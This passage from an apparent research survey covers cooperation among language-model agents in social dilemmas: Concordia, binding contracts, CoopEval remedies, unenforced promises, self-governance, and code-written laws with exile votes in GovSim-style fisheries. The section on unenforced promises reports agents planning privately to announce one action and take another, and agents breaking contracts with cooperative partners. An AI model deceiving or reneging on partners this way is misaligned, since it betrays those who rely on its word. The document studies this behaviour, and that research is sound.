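In Emergence World, the same ten agents live together from start to finish. The 2024 Concordia contest tested how well agents cooperate with partners and in situations their designers had never seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest's design and results.

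Concordia worlds consist entirely of text. An agent describes in ordinary language what it wants to do. A narrator called the Game Master, run by a language model, then decides what happens and tells each agent what it observes. Agents aren't limited to a fixed list of tools, but the outcome of what they attempt depends on the narrator's judgement.

The contest used five kinds of situation:

- Friends choose which pub to meet in, though they prefer different ones.
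- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher pay or keep earning while others strike.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and each has to contribute to it.
- Contestants on a reality show talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

Every team's agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so no team could win by using a stronger one. Teams wrote only the surrounding program, which controlled memory, prompts and calculations. The organisers tested the 25 final entries in 14 scenarios they had kept hidden.

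In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority and met a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. An agent might do well as a resident because its copies cooperate with one another, but fail as a visitor because it cannot recognise how others cooperate.

Each agent's score measured its own results, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible in each scenario to 1 for the best. The average was 0.426, and only five entries did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Scores varied widely, and the average in one scenario was close to 0.9. When a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, expected scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each requirement.

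The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent had to cooperate skilfully to do well for itself, although defecting could bring short-term gains. An agent could therefore score badly because it was greedy, failed to persuade the others or lost track of its aim, so a low score is not direct evidence of selfishness. Smith and colleagues observed both selfish decisions and distraction. The scores may also contain errors, because a language model derived them from the narrator's account of events.

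The results give two reasons to doubt that cooperation in one setting will carry over to another. Several teams reported that their agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the hidden ones, perhaps because the teams had tuned them to the practice set. Rankings also depended on the partners. When the six top entries played one another, the one rated highest in the main evaluation came last under the same rating system. The winner, which looked for common ground while tracking its own expected profit, had placed fourth in the main evaluation.

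Gemma 2 9B is now an old and weak model, so the scores are little evidence of what current models can do. The resident and visitor design would still be useful in a simulated town. Researchers could place one Grok agent among nine Claude agents, and one Claude agent among nine Grok agents, while keeping the roles fixed. This would show much more clearly than the mixed town how much neighbours change an agent's behaviour.

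## Can agents escape the dilemma by making binding contracts?

In the OpenSocialJax orchard, Claude agents stopped leaving apples to regrow because they expected rivals to eat them. They might have kept leaving apples if they had a guarantee that the others would too. A binding contract, which the environment or a judge enforces, can provide that guarantee. If dilemmas persist because agents cannot commit, agents that can sign such contracts should cooperate without becoming any less selfish. If they sign and still do badly, there must be another cause, such as poor bargaining or harmful behaviour that the contract doesn't cover.

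### How a contract changes the payoffs

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) develops the theory of binding contracts for reinforcement learners. One agent proposes a contract before play begins, and any other agent can veto it. The contract transfers reward between agents depending on their actions. In Cleanup, for example, an agent that wants to eat apples could offer a fixed amount of reward for each polluted cell that a teammate cleans. Agents can still take any action, but the transfers happen automatically, so no agent can avoid them.

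The worked example is a Prisoner's Dilemma with losses instead of gains. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, and if both defect, the payments cancel out.

| A player's choice | Payoff if the partner cooperates | Payoff if the partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

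Defecting is always better by 1 without the contract, but cooperating is always better by 0.5 with it. Selfish players would also choose to sign, because two of them get −2 each without the contract and −1 each with it. A fine for keeping the unit in the five-player public goods game would work the same way, and the group as a whole would lose nothing if the fine went to the other players.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every stable outcome gives the group its highest possible total reward. An outcome is stable if no agent could gain by changing its behaviour at any point in the game. Agents veto any contract that leaves them worse off than having none, so a proposer can get at most the highest possible group total minus what the others would earn without a contract. Some contract reaches that limit by penalising every departure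 from the group's best plan enough to deter it, and a selfish proposer will choose it.

The proposer also keeps the whole gain, so the theorem's contracts remove the waste in a social dilemma but not the unfairness. In the example above, the proposer could demand a signing fee of 1, which would leave its partner with −2, the same as without a deal.

It also assumes that every agent sees the full state of the world, that contracts can refer to any state and action (or at least to states that reveal who deviated), and that agents can transfer very large rewards. These assumptions are easier to meet in a grid world than in an open-ended environment. In experiments with reinforcement learners, including in Cleanup and Harvest, groups with contracts earned nearly as much total reward as a single controller of all the agents.

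### An early test in Minecraft

Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, tested contracts between language-model agents. They adapted Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing and revising programs. They removed the parts that set its goals and store its skills, and added a negotiation stage and a judge. The agents bargain over a contract in ordinary language, then write programs to earn as much as they can. They revise these programs using their own assessment and the judge's feedback.

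In the first world, Double-Vein, two players called Gizmo and Glitch earn points by mining iron and diamonds. The same ore can be worth more points to one player than to the other, and only one of the two pickaxes can mine diamonds. Without a contract, the players divided the ore as selfish players would, and some of it went to the player who valued it less.

In the published negotiation, the 12 pieces of iron are worth 4 emeralds each to Gizmo, or 48 in total. The six diamonds are worth 5 each to Glitch, or 30 in total. The players agreed at once that each would mine the ore it valued more, then bargained over how much Gizmo should pay Glitch:

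| Offer | Payment to Glitch | Gizmo ends with | Glitch ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo's first | 10 | 38 | 40 |
| Glitch's first | 14 | 34 | 44 |
| Gizmo's second | 9 | 39 | 39 |
| Glitch's second, accepted | 11 | 37 | 41 |

Glitch asked for 14 because it compared its own 40 emeralds with Gizmo's 48, forgetting that Gizmo would already have paid 10. Gizmo corrected the sum and offered 9, which would have split the total evenly. Glitch then argued that diamonds take more effort to mine, and Gizmo accepted 11. The total was 78 in every version, so the bargaining only affected how they shared it. They did better than they would have without a contract because each agreed to leave the other's ore alone.

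The second world is a Minecraft version of Cleanup. Players harvest three giant mushrooms, which regrow only while the river contains fewer than seven blocks of slime. The most efficient arrangement the researchers found was a contract under which each player kept to a single job. Another contract had the players swap jobs regularly, which earned less because switching takes time, but still more than having no contract. The agents created a division of labour that in many systems the designer would have assigned.

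Yocum and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, and so does the thesis version by Yocum (2024). The project summary presents two contracts for each world and does not give the number of runs, so it shows that contracts can help but not how often they do. It also does not show how much of the improvement came from enforcement, since agents that only talked about who should mine what might have divided the ore just as well.

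### Contracts in code and in plain language

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a larger test that separates promises from contracts. In this board game, two copies of the same model each cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green chips for the start and goal squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who does not reach it gets nothing.

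In the main version, players can't swap chips. They can only promise to use their own chips for some of each other's steps later, and they can break these promises. Suppose each player needs the other to do this for two steps. If both keep their promises, each uses six chips and finishes with 70 points. But a player who accepts this help and then refuses to return it uses only four chips and finishes with 80, while its partner is stranded with 0.

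The players can also negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before anyone moves. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds:

- *A code contract for steps.* A judge model turns the agreement into a list of squares and who pays for each. Both players must approve the list, and the program then makes the payments automatically.
- *A plain-language contract for steps.* The judge keeps the whole conversation and rereads it at each turn to decide whether the agreement covers the proposed move.
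- *A code contract for points.* Players agree to transfer up to 20 points when one of them reaches the goal, which comes closest to the reward transfers of Christoffersen and colleagues.

The researchers tested six models on 80 boards. Each model played each board once per contract type, except GPT-4.1, which played five times. Without contracts, the pairs earned 77% of the maximum on average. Players failed to deliver 32% of the promised payments that came due, including cases where they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

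Contracts for steps, written in code, raised average earnings to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both players reached the goal in 79% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without any contract. Plain-language contracts lowered that 61% rate to 46%.

Plain-language and code contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game. The two players needed help with four, so they still had to arrange some payments during play. They proposed 1.4 such arrangements per game with a plain-language contract, compared with 3.0 with a code contract. When they declined an offer of help, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time with a plain-language contract and 74% with a code contract. It seems that a vague agreement made players think they had already arranged everything they needed, whereas a list of squares made it easier to see which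 ones were missing.

Broken promises were one obstacle, but some models were evidently also worse at finding a workable deal in the first place. GPT-4.1 broke 23% of its promises and Llama Scout broke 53%, yet both players finished in only 43% of GPT-4.1's games, compared with 71% of Llama Scout's.

On other boards, the red player could finish alone but the blue player needed help. On these boards, code contracts for steps raised the blue player's average score by 68% and left the red player's about the same. In 49% of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares, although in theory the red player could have demanded most of the gain. An equal exchange saves the red player no chips overall unless it also opens up a shorter route.

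Contracts for points were much less equal. On 39% of these boards, only one player was due any points from the other. On average, Red players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured 7.4 more points than they gave away. The kind of exchange a contract allows can therefore affect who benefits as well as whether players cooperate.

### Contracts compared with other remedies

A contract is one of several ways to make cooperation worthwhile. *CoopEval* compares four of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named the lower price also takes $2 from the other, so each gains by slightly undercutting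 the other.

The researchers told six models to maximise their own points. In a single round with no remedy, the newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. The remedies were:

- *Repetition.* The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see what happened in the last three rounds.
- *Reputation.* Players change partners every round but can see a partner's record. In a fuller version, they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
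- *Mediation.* A player can let a mediator choose for it. Everyone knows the mediator's rule, which depends on who else has delegated.
- *Contracts.* Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A mediator can make cooperation safe without moving any money. Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, a player gets 2 points by delegating too and 1 by defecting independently. If the partner does not delegate, delegating gives the same result as defecting. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating.

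Nobody gave the agents a mediator or a contract. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted for the proposals they found acceptable, and the most popular proposal went into the game, where players could still decline to use it. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| Remedy | Average payoff | Highest-scoring model | Lowest-scoring model | Average after selection |
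|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | GPT-5.2, 0.14 | GPT-4o, −0.13 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.65 | GPT-4o, 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | Qwen3-30B, 0.40 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.20 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Qwen3-30B, 0.32 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 0.09 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, 0.87 | GPT-4o, 0.24 | 1.00 |
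| Contracts | 0.80 | Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning, 1.14 | GPT-4o, 0.45 | 1.00 |

Contracts worked best on average, partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, no matter what the others did. Mediation did less well because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest. A model can score above 1 with contracts because it also receives payments from others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 0.56, which the researchers attribute to it sometimes being too nice to models that defected.

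Reputation was the weakest of the four remedies, although in theory each can sustain full cooperation. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. More information about the past reduced cooperation, much as longer records did in the study by Liu and colleagues.

To see what happens when users switch to better-performing models, the researchers simulated 1,000 steps in which models with above-average payoffs spread. With no remedy, this eliminated the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it brought cooperation close to 100%, because models that handled the remedy badly became less common. In a simulation of 512 users by Willis and colleagues, copying those with high payoffs destroyed cooperation in large groups. Copying spreads behavior that earns high payoffs, so its effect depends on whether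 the rules reward cooperation.

The games in CoopEval had two or three players and a few known actions, and enforcement was free and perfect. Even under these conditions, the theory does not guarantee cooperation, because if everyone expects the others to reject every contract and defect, no player can gain by acting differently.

### Promises that nothing enforces

Contracts would matter less if agents kept their word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked groups of five agents to plan privately, announce an action publicly, and then act, over ten rounds. The announcements were not binding. The study used six games and three models, with 20 trials for each combination.

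All three models broke their announcements often in some games and rarely in others. GPT-5.2 broke them 96.7% of the time in a game where diners split a restaurant bill and each gains by ordering the expensive meal, but 15.3% of the time in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0% in Weakest Link to 61.9% in a game where one player must volunteer to take a loss for the group. Llama-4-Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.

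Where announcements were least reliable, agents had written in their private plans, for more than 90% of the broken announcements, that they would announce one thing and do another. But the procedure asked agents for an intended action and a planned announcement separately, which may have suggested to them that the two could differ.

An agent can break its announcement and still cooperate. In the restaurant game, Llama agents typically announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which earned them 2.99 points each, close to the 3 for full cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2. An agent can also defect while keeping its word, by announcing that it will contribute nothing and then contributing nothing. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round but few by the ninth or tenth. Their later announcements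 were therefore more informative, but this doesn't show that they contributed more.

In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others did not, which created gaps in earnings that lasted all ten rounds.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, found that a detailed agreement does not solve the dilemma by itself. In their simulation, a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract, then carry it out over several weeks of payments and production, with nothing to enforce it. Depending on the model and conditions, agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. They still did so when the terms were easier to meet. Instructions or incentives against cheating cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned significantly less.

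The agents also did not add clauses for unexpected events, such as price changes or spoiled goods, unless prompted. When conditions were highly uncertain, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

### What a contract cannot cover

Careful drafting could fix some of these gaps, but not all. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue that when a contract cannot distinguish all the circumstances that matter, selfish agents will lose some welfare that they can recover only by caring about one another.

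Suppose two firms' agents develop software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but it can't enforce how hard they work if no one can observe their effort. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent that works hard reduces its own payoff by 3 and produces a benefit of 4, which the two share equally. A selfish agent would lose 1 by working hard, so it does the minimum, even though each would gain 1 if both worked hard.

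Huang and colleagues model concern for others by having each agent maximise

own payoff + λ × the group's total payoff

where λ is 0 for a purely selfish agent. In the example, high effort changes an agent's own payoff by −1 and the group's total by +1, so the agent works hard once λ is above 1.

Their theorem groups together possible states of the world that a contract, or any other set of rules, cannot distinguish. In some of these groups, no single plan is best in every state. They assume that, whatever the rules, in some states selfish agents have no stable outcome that is best for the group.

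Since the rules can't distinguish the states in a set, selfish agents face the same game in all of them. In some of those states, even the best stable outcome falls short of the group's maximum. These states have positive probability, so the average loss is also positive. Agents with a high enough λ avoid the loss because they respond to what is best for the group in the actual state.

The theorem's conclusion rests mostly on the assumption that selfish agents will miss the best outcome in some states, so it does not show that every real contract wastes something. Huang and colleagues accept that the theorem fails if a contract can cover everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. It therefore does not contradict Christoffersen and colleagues, whose contracts can refer to every state and action. The practical disagreement is about which of these cases is closer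 to the settings where agents will work.

To test the idea, Huang and colleagues added a hidden choice between high and low effort to the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. (In the theorem, the rules cannot tell states of the world apart, whereas in these games they cannot see part of what the agents do.) They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave a third set neither instruction. The table shows the average efficiency of five models:

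| Game and contract | Told to be selfish | Neither instruction | Told to help the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, plain language, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, code, enforced | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15.1% | 28.1% | 100% |
| Stag Hunt, plain language, unenforced | 16.7% | 94.4% | 99.5% |
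| Stag Hunt, code, enforced | 32.1% | 82.4% | 97.7% |

The selfish agents behaved as the theory predicts. Under enforced contracts, they chose the visible cooperative action 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% in the Stag Hunt, but they often put in less effort. When the researchers removed the hidden choice, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents under these contracts shrank from at least 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

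The near-perfect scores in the last column are less informative, because the prompt told those agents to maximise what the researchers were measuring. The middle column is more surprising, because agents with neither instruction did badly without a contract but reached about 90% efficiency with one that nothing enforced, even though they could have secretly put in less effort. Huang and colleagues estimate that λ is about zero for four of the five models, but their estimate comes from games without contracts. A model that doesn't volunteer high effort may still keep an agreement to provide it, and an incomplete contract may then lose much less than the theorem suggests.

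Agents could also make contracts in a version of GovSim's fishery. Enforced contracts failed there because agents set catch limits far too low, even when the fish regrew at a known rate and a perfect contract was possible. In the least group-minded setting, an enforced contract extended average survival from 6.2 months to 8.3 but cut efficiency from 84% to 65%. Agents renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which their contract was clearly inefficient.

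Making agents care about the group worked better in the fishery, where the total catch was about 120 units higher at the most group-minded setting than at the least. But Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can still cause a collapse and profit from the others' restraint. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for evidence of concern for others before agreeing to cooperate. Nobody has yet tried this in these experiments.

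## Can a group of agents write and keep its own laws?

When two agents sign a binding contract, the software usually enforces it for free. A group that governs itself has to provide its own enforcement, which takes time, energy or money. Suppose four players contribute in the five-player public goods game and one keeps its unit. Each contributor gets 1.6 and the free-rider gets 2.6. Now suppose any contributor can pay 0.5 to police the round and fine a free-rider 0.7. The fifth player would then do better by contributing, and everyone would get 2. But the contributor who paid for the policing would end with 1.5, less than the 1.6 it had before, so a selfish contributor leaves the policing to someone else. If all four do this, nobody polices and each gets 1.6, when they could have shared the cost and had about 1.9 each.

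*Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* describes the second-order free-rider problem, in which cooperators who don't punish free-riders do better than those who do. According to *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, the non-punishers displace the punishers over time, which leaves the group open to ordinary free-riders again. *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods* (Sasaki, Uchida and Chen, 2015) points out that police forces and courts have the same weakness, because people can benefit from them without helping to pay.

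Human communities often do write and keep their own rules. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments overharvest a shared resource, but take less and earn more once they can talk to each other. Studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world also led her to doubt that governments always protect such resources better than their users do. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists what successful communities have in common. They define who may use the resource, match what people take to what they put in, let most users take part in changing the rules, and have monitors who are at least partly accountable.

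### Obeying one of their number

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a less democratic route to order, based on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo each start with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and eat 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, each can farm, trade, give something away or rob another agent. The victim can fight back or concede. An agent that concedes becomes the robber's permanent subordinate. The robber can then take whatever it likes from the subordinate but is expected to protect it from others.

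In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robberies fell from 39.1% of actions before all agents came under one ruler to 3.7% afterwards. Farming rose from 47.7% to 73.7%, and offers to trade from 13.2% to 22.8%.

The simulation's rules push strongly towards this outcome. Submission never expires, and an agent that submits brings its own subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents can fall but never rise. The rules also directly account for some of the peace, because subordinates may not resist their superior.

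The prompts encouraged the earlier conflict. They described each agent as self-centred and unrestrained by ethical considerations, and presented robbery as a way to gain food and status. Agents with less than a day's food had to rob. Yet food was not very scarce at the start, since 10 units of land produced an average of 5 units of food a day, five times what an agent ate. The prompt for robbery victims advised conceding only after many defeats by the same robber, so agents that fought, kept losing and then gave in were roughly following it.

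The result also depended on the method for sampling the model's answers. When Dai and colleagues restricted sampling to the more probable answers, agents only robbed and resisted. The agents' four actions did not include punishing a robber, so the simulation could not show whether a ruler would make sacrifices to keep the peace.

### Norms that agents enforce themselves

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* studies a group of agents with no ruler. Agents choose how much effort to put into harvesting without being told how effort affects their long-run payoff. They then see what a few others did and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one of them. They also see how higher earners behaved and may imitate them. Finally, each agent proposes a norm in plain language and the group votes. Everyone receives the winning norm, but the agents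 have to enforce it themselves.

The resource's growth rate was 0.2 in a harsh world and 0.6 in a rich one, and a run ended when the resource collapsed or the first agent starved. In the harsh world, groups running on larger models lasted longer if they started with altruistic beliefs, while groups running on smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich world, DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30 rounds.

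To see what kept groups going, the researchers tested three models with imitation, the group norm or both removed. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Imitation alone extended this to 17.6 rounds, and voting on a norm alone extended it to 27.1. The average over all versions was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for the complete version if each version had the same number of runs. Adding imitation to voting seems to have made groups fail slightly sooner, likely because the highest earner in a shared fishery, whom others would imitate, may be the one overfishing. Voting did not help every model. GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two models.

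The direct test of punishment used simple rule-following programs, which depleted the resource faster after the researchers switched punishment off. This does not show whether language models would keep punishing others when doing so lowers their own payoff. In the public goods game with optional sanctions, language models rewarded one another more often than they punished one another.

### Reputations and elected leaders

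Refusing to deal with a free-rider can take fewer resources than punishing it. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent rates its partner and itself, may gossip about the partner, and decides whether to stay in contact.

With RepuNet, agents cooperated 93% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 85% in a voluntary energy-saving programme and 98% in an investment game. Without it, the rates were 9%, 19% and 17%. Removing only gossip lowered RepuNet's cooperation rates by at most four percentage points, so direct experience mattered much more.

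In *CoopEval*, by contrast, reputation was the weakest of four remedies. Players could see a partner's record but could not choose their partners, whereas RepuNet's agents could stop dealing with a defector. That may explain the difference, although the models and prompts also differed. If so, reputation can do less for a fishery, where agents cannot avoid a greedy neighbour without leaving the lake.

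A group can also choose someone to propose its policy. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to a version of GovSim. In most runs, four agents were candidates with assigned attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive, and the other four voted on their policies in each cycle. The winning policy guided the group but was not binding. Groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders and lasted 128.6% longer.

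Some of this gain may have come from the candidates. The researchers told several of them, but no agents in the leaderless groups, to value the group's reward, and these candidates usually took less than their sustainable share.

Groups with elected leaders also harvested 16.7% more in total and survived 35.5% longer than groups with fixed leaders. But the fixed leaders included competitive ones, whose groups often collapsed in the first cycle. Elections protected groups from being stuck with such a leader. When GPT-4o agents were instructed to be truthful, though, groups with a fixed "prosocial" leader did better than groups with elections. They harvested 221 units compared with 179, and shared the harvest more equally, scoring 0.97 compared with 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality.

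### Laws written as code

Rehm let agents write laws that nobody could break. In GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 tons of fish a round to survive. After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, set penalties, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or remove members.

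A checker first runs each proposal on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a constraint, for instance by creating resources from nothing, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a preview of the immediate effects. If a majority approves, the software applies the law every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

These laws are enforced automatically, so agents do not have to police one another, and no agent can leave that work to others. Automatic enforcement also makes these laws different from the constitution in Emergence World, which forbade theft and arson but left agents able to commit them.

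Rehm tested eight models in three fisheries, with five runs each, and compared groups that could pass laws with groups that could only talk. A run succeeded if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved:

| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round, at its lowest | Amount five agents need | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Declining | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
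| Fatal | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

In the abundant fishery, 30 of 40 runs succeeded with laws, compared with 21 of 40 without. When the runs were compared in matched pairs, the run with laws did better in 12 pairs and worse in three (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211, so the improvement is promising but could be due to chance.

The effect also varied between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. A catch cap suits groups like Haiku's, whose moderate catches had added up to too much, because it limits every agent at once, so none has to trust the others.

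Caps cannot solve the problem in the fatal fishery. Each of the five agents needs at least 7 tons of catch to survive, or 35 in total, but the lake can sustain only 28, exactly enough for four. The checker rejects any cap that would starve an agent. The group must therefore remove someone, find another source of food or let members starve.

### Voting on who has to leave

Across the three fisheries, agents made 2,171 valid proposals and passed about a quarter of them. They passed 35.4% of catch caps and 23.4% of welfare payments. Laws whose preview named someone for exile made up 16.9% of proposals, but only 1.6% of these passed.

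Almost all removal laws used a general criterion instead of naming an agent, so authors learned from the preview which agents their law would apply to. In the fatal fishery, without longer reasoning, authors voted for their own removal law 66% of the time when the preview named only other agents, and 19% of the time when it named the author.

Agents may also have voted no because a law would expel more agents than necessary. Removing one agent was enough if the stock was healthy, but 91 of the 118 removal laws that named victims in the fatal fishery would have expelled at least two. Some groups, though, had probably depleted the lake too far for four agents to survive. The only one of those 91 laws to pass expelled four of the five agents, including its author, and the group avoided starvation. This is a success under Rehm's measure, which counts exile separately from starvation.

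Rehm tested how the ballot itself affected votes, using a law that one group had passed. The law cuts catches when the stock falls below a threshold and removes any agent that cannot meet its needs after the cut. Rehm varied the threshold so that the removal would happen either immediately, with the victim named in the preview, or only in a later crisis. Models voted for the immediate version 8.3% of the time and the deferred version 54.7% of the time.

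A follow-up experiment varied timing and naming separately. These are the shares of votes in favour:

| When the removal happens | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| In a later crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Timing had the larger effect. Naming the victim of a deferred removal cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3% when the victim was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it was another agent.

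Most voters gave reasons that showed they knew the deferred law could remove someone, but a deferred removal may never happen. Across Rehm's experiments, groups enacted 66 removal laws whose preview named no one, and only 24 of those laws were in runs that later removed a member. A voter could sensibly accept some risk of exile in return for a rule that protects the lake in a crisis, so inconsistency does not explain the whole gap between 8.3% and 54.7%.

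Deferral may also delay the removal until it is too late to prevent starvation. All seven runs with a removal in the first three rounds avoided starvation, but only one of the six runs whose first removal came after at least six rounds did. The samples are small, and groups that acted early may have been healthier to begin with.

In another test, the models voted on a proposed law that would immediately remove one agent. Telling voters that the removed agent would not survive long lowered approval of removing a peer by 10 percentage points. Telling them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered approval by 28 points. The law met none of those conditions, so the models may have applied a stated rule more readily than they weighed the harm.

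### A treasury, longer reasoning or a single ruler

Rehm also tried three changes to the fatal fishery. One gave the group a treasury of 100 units at the start, another let the models reason at length, and the third let one agent enact laws without a vote:

| Version of the fatal fishery | Runs without starvation | Removal laws enacted, out of those proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 |
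| Single ruler | 15.0% | 32 of 32 |
| Longer reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 |
| Treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 |

With the single ruler, every removal law took effect, but only six of 40 runs succeeded, so voting was not the only obstacle. The improvement over majority voting could be due to chance (p = .062). Rulers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano never proposed a removal, and none of their groups succeeded. Rulers also enacted only 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 in groups with longer reasoning.

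Longer reasoning raised the pass rate for all laws from 23.6% to 62.0%. It also helped agents accept exile, and the groups that reached the end had only about 2.2 members left on average.

The treasury worked by making exile unnecessary. At the fishery's lowest level, five agents need 7 more tons per round than the lake can sustain, so 100 units would cover the shortfall for 14 rounds. But the agents still had to pass a law to pay the money out and keep their fishing within limits. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 in three each. The other five models never succeeded. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups produced no valid laws, so their treasury stayed untouched.

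Laws that agents make themselves are most useful when a rule would leave every member better off, as a catch cap does in a lake that can feed everyone. Each agent then has a selfish reason to vote for the rule, and automatic enforcement stops the others from cheating. When there is too little for everyone, any law leaves some agents worse off, so they fight over votes instead of fish. Agents could prevent this by saving in good times, but they would have to agree to do so before the shortage. This was possible in the declining fishery, where the early surplus was just enough to carry all five agents through the later shortage. But groups that could pass laws succeeded there in two of 40 runs, the same number as groups that could not.

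## Is the self-interest the model's own or the experimenter's?

In most experiments so far, the researchers gave the agents a reason to act in their own interest. Piatti and colleagues told theirs to earn as much as they could in the long run, *CoopEval* instructed each model to maximise its own points, and Dai and colleagues described their agents as self-centred. If such agents then ruin a shared resource, their behaviour may come more from the instructions than from the model.

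Researchers knew early on that a prompt could make an agent act selfishly. In *Investigating Emergent Goal-Like Behavior in Large Language Models using Experimental Economics*, Phelps and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 descriptions of altruistic and selfish characters and had it play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model behaved as described to some extent, but it adapted poorly to whether its partner reciprocated. An experiment like this measures how well a model can play a selfish character, not how selfish the model itself is.

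### The objection

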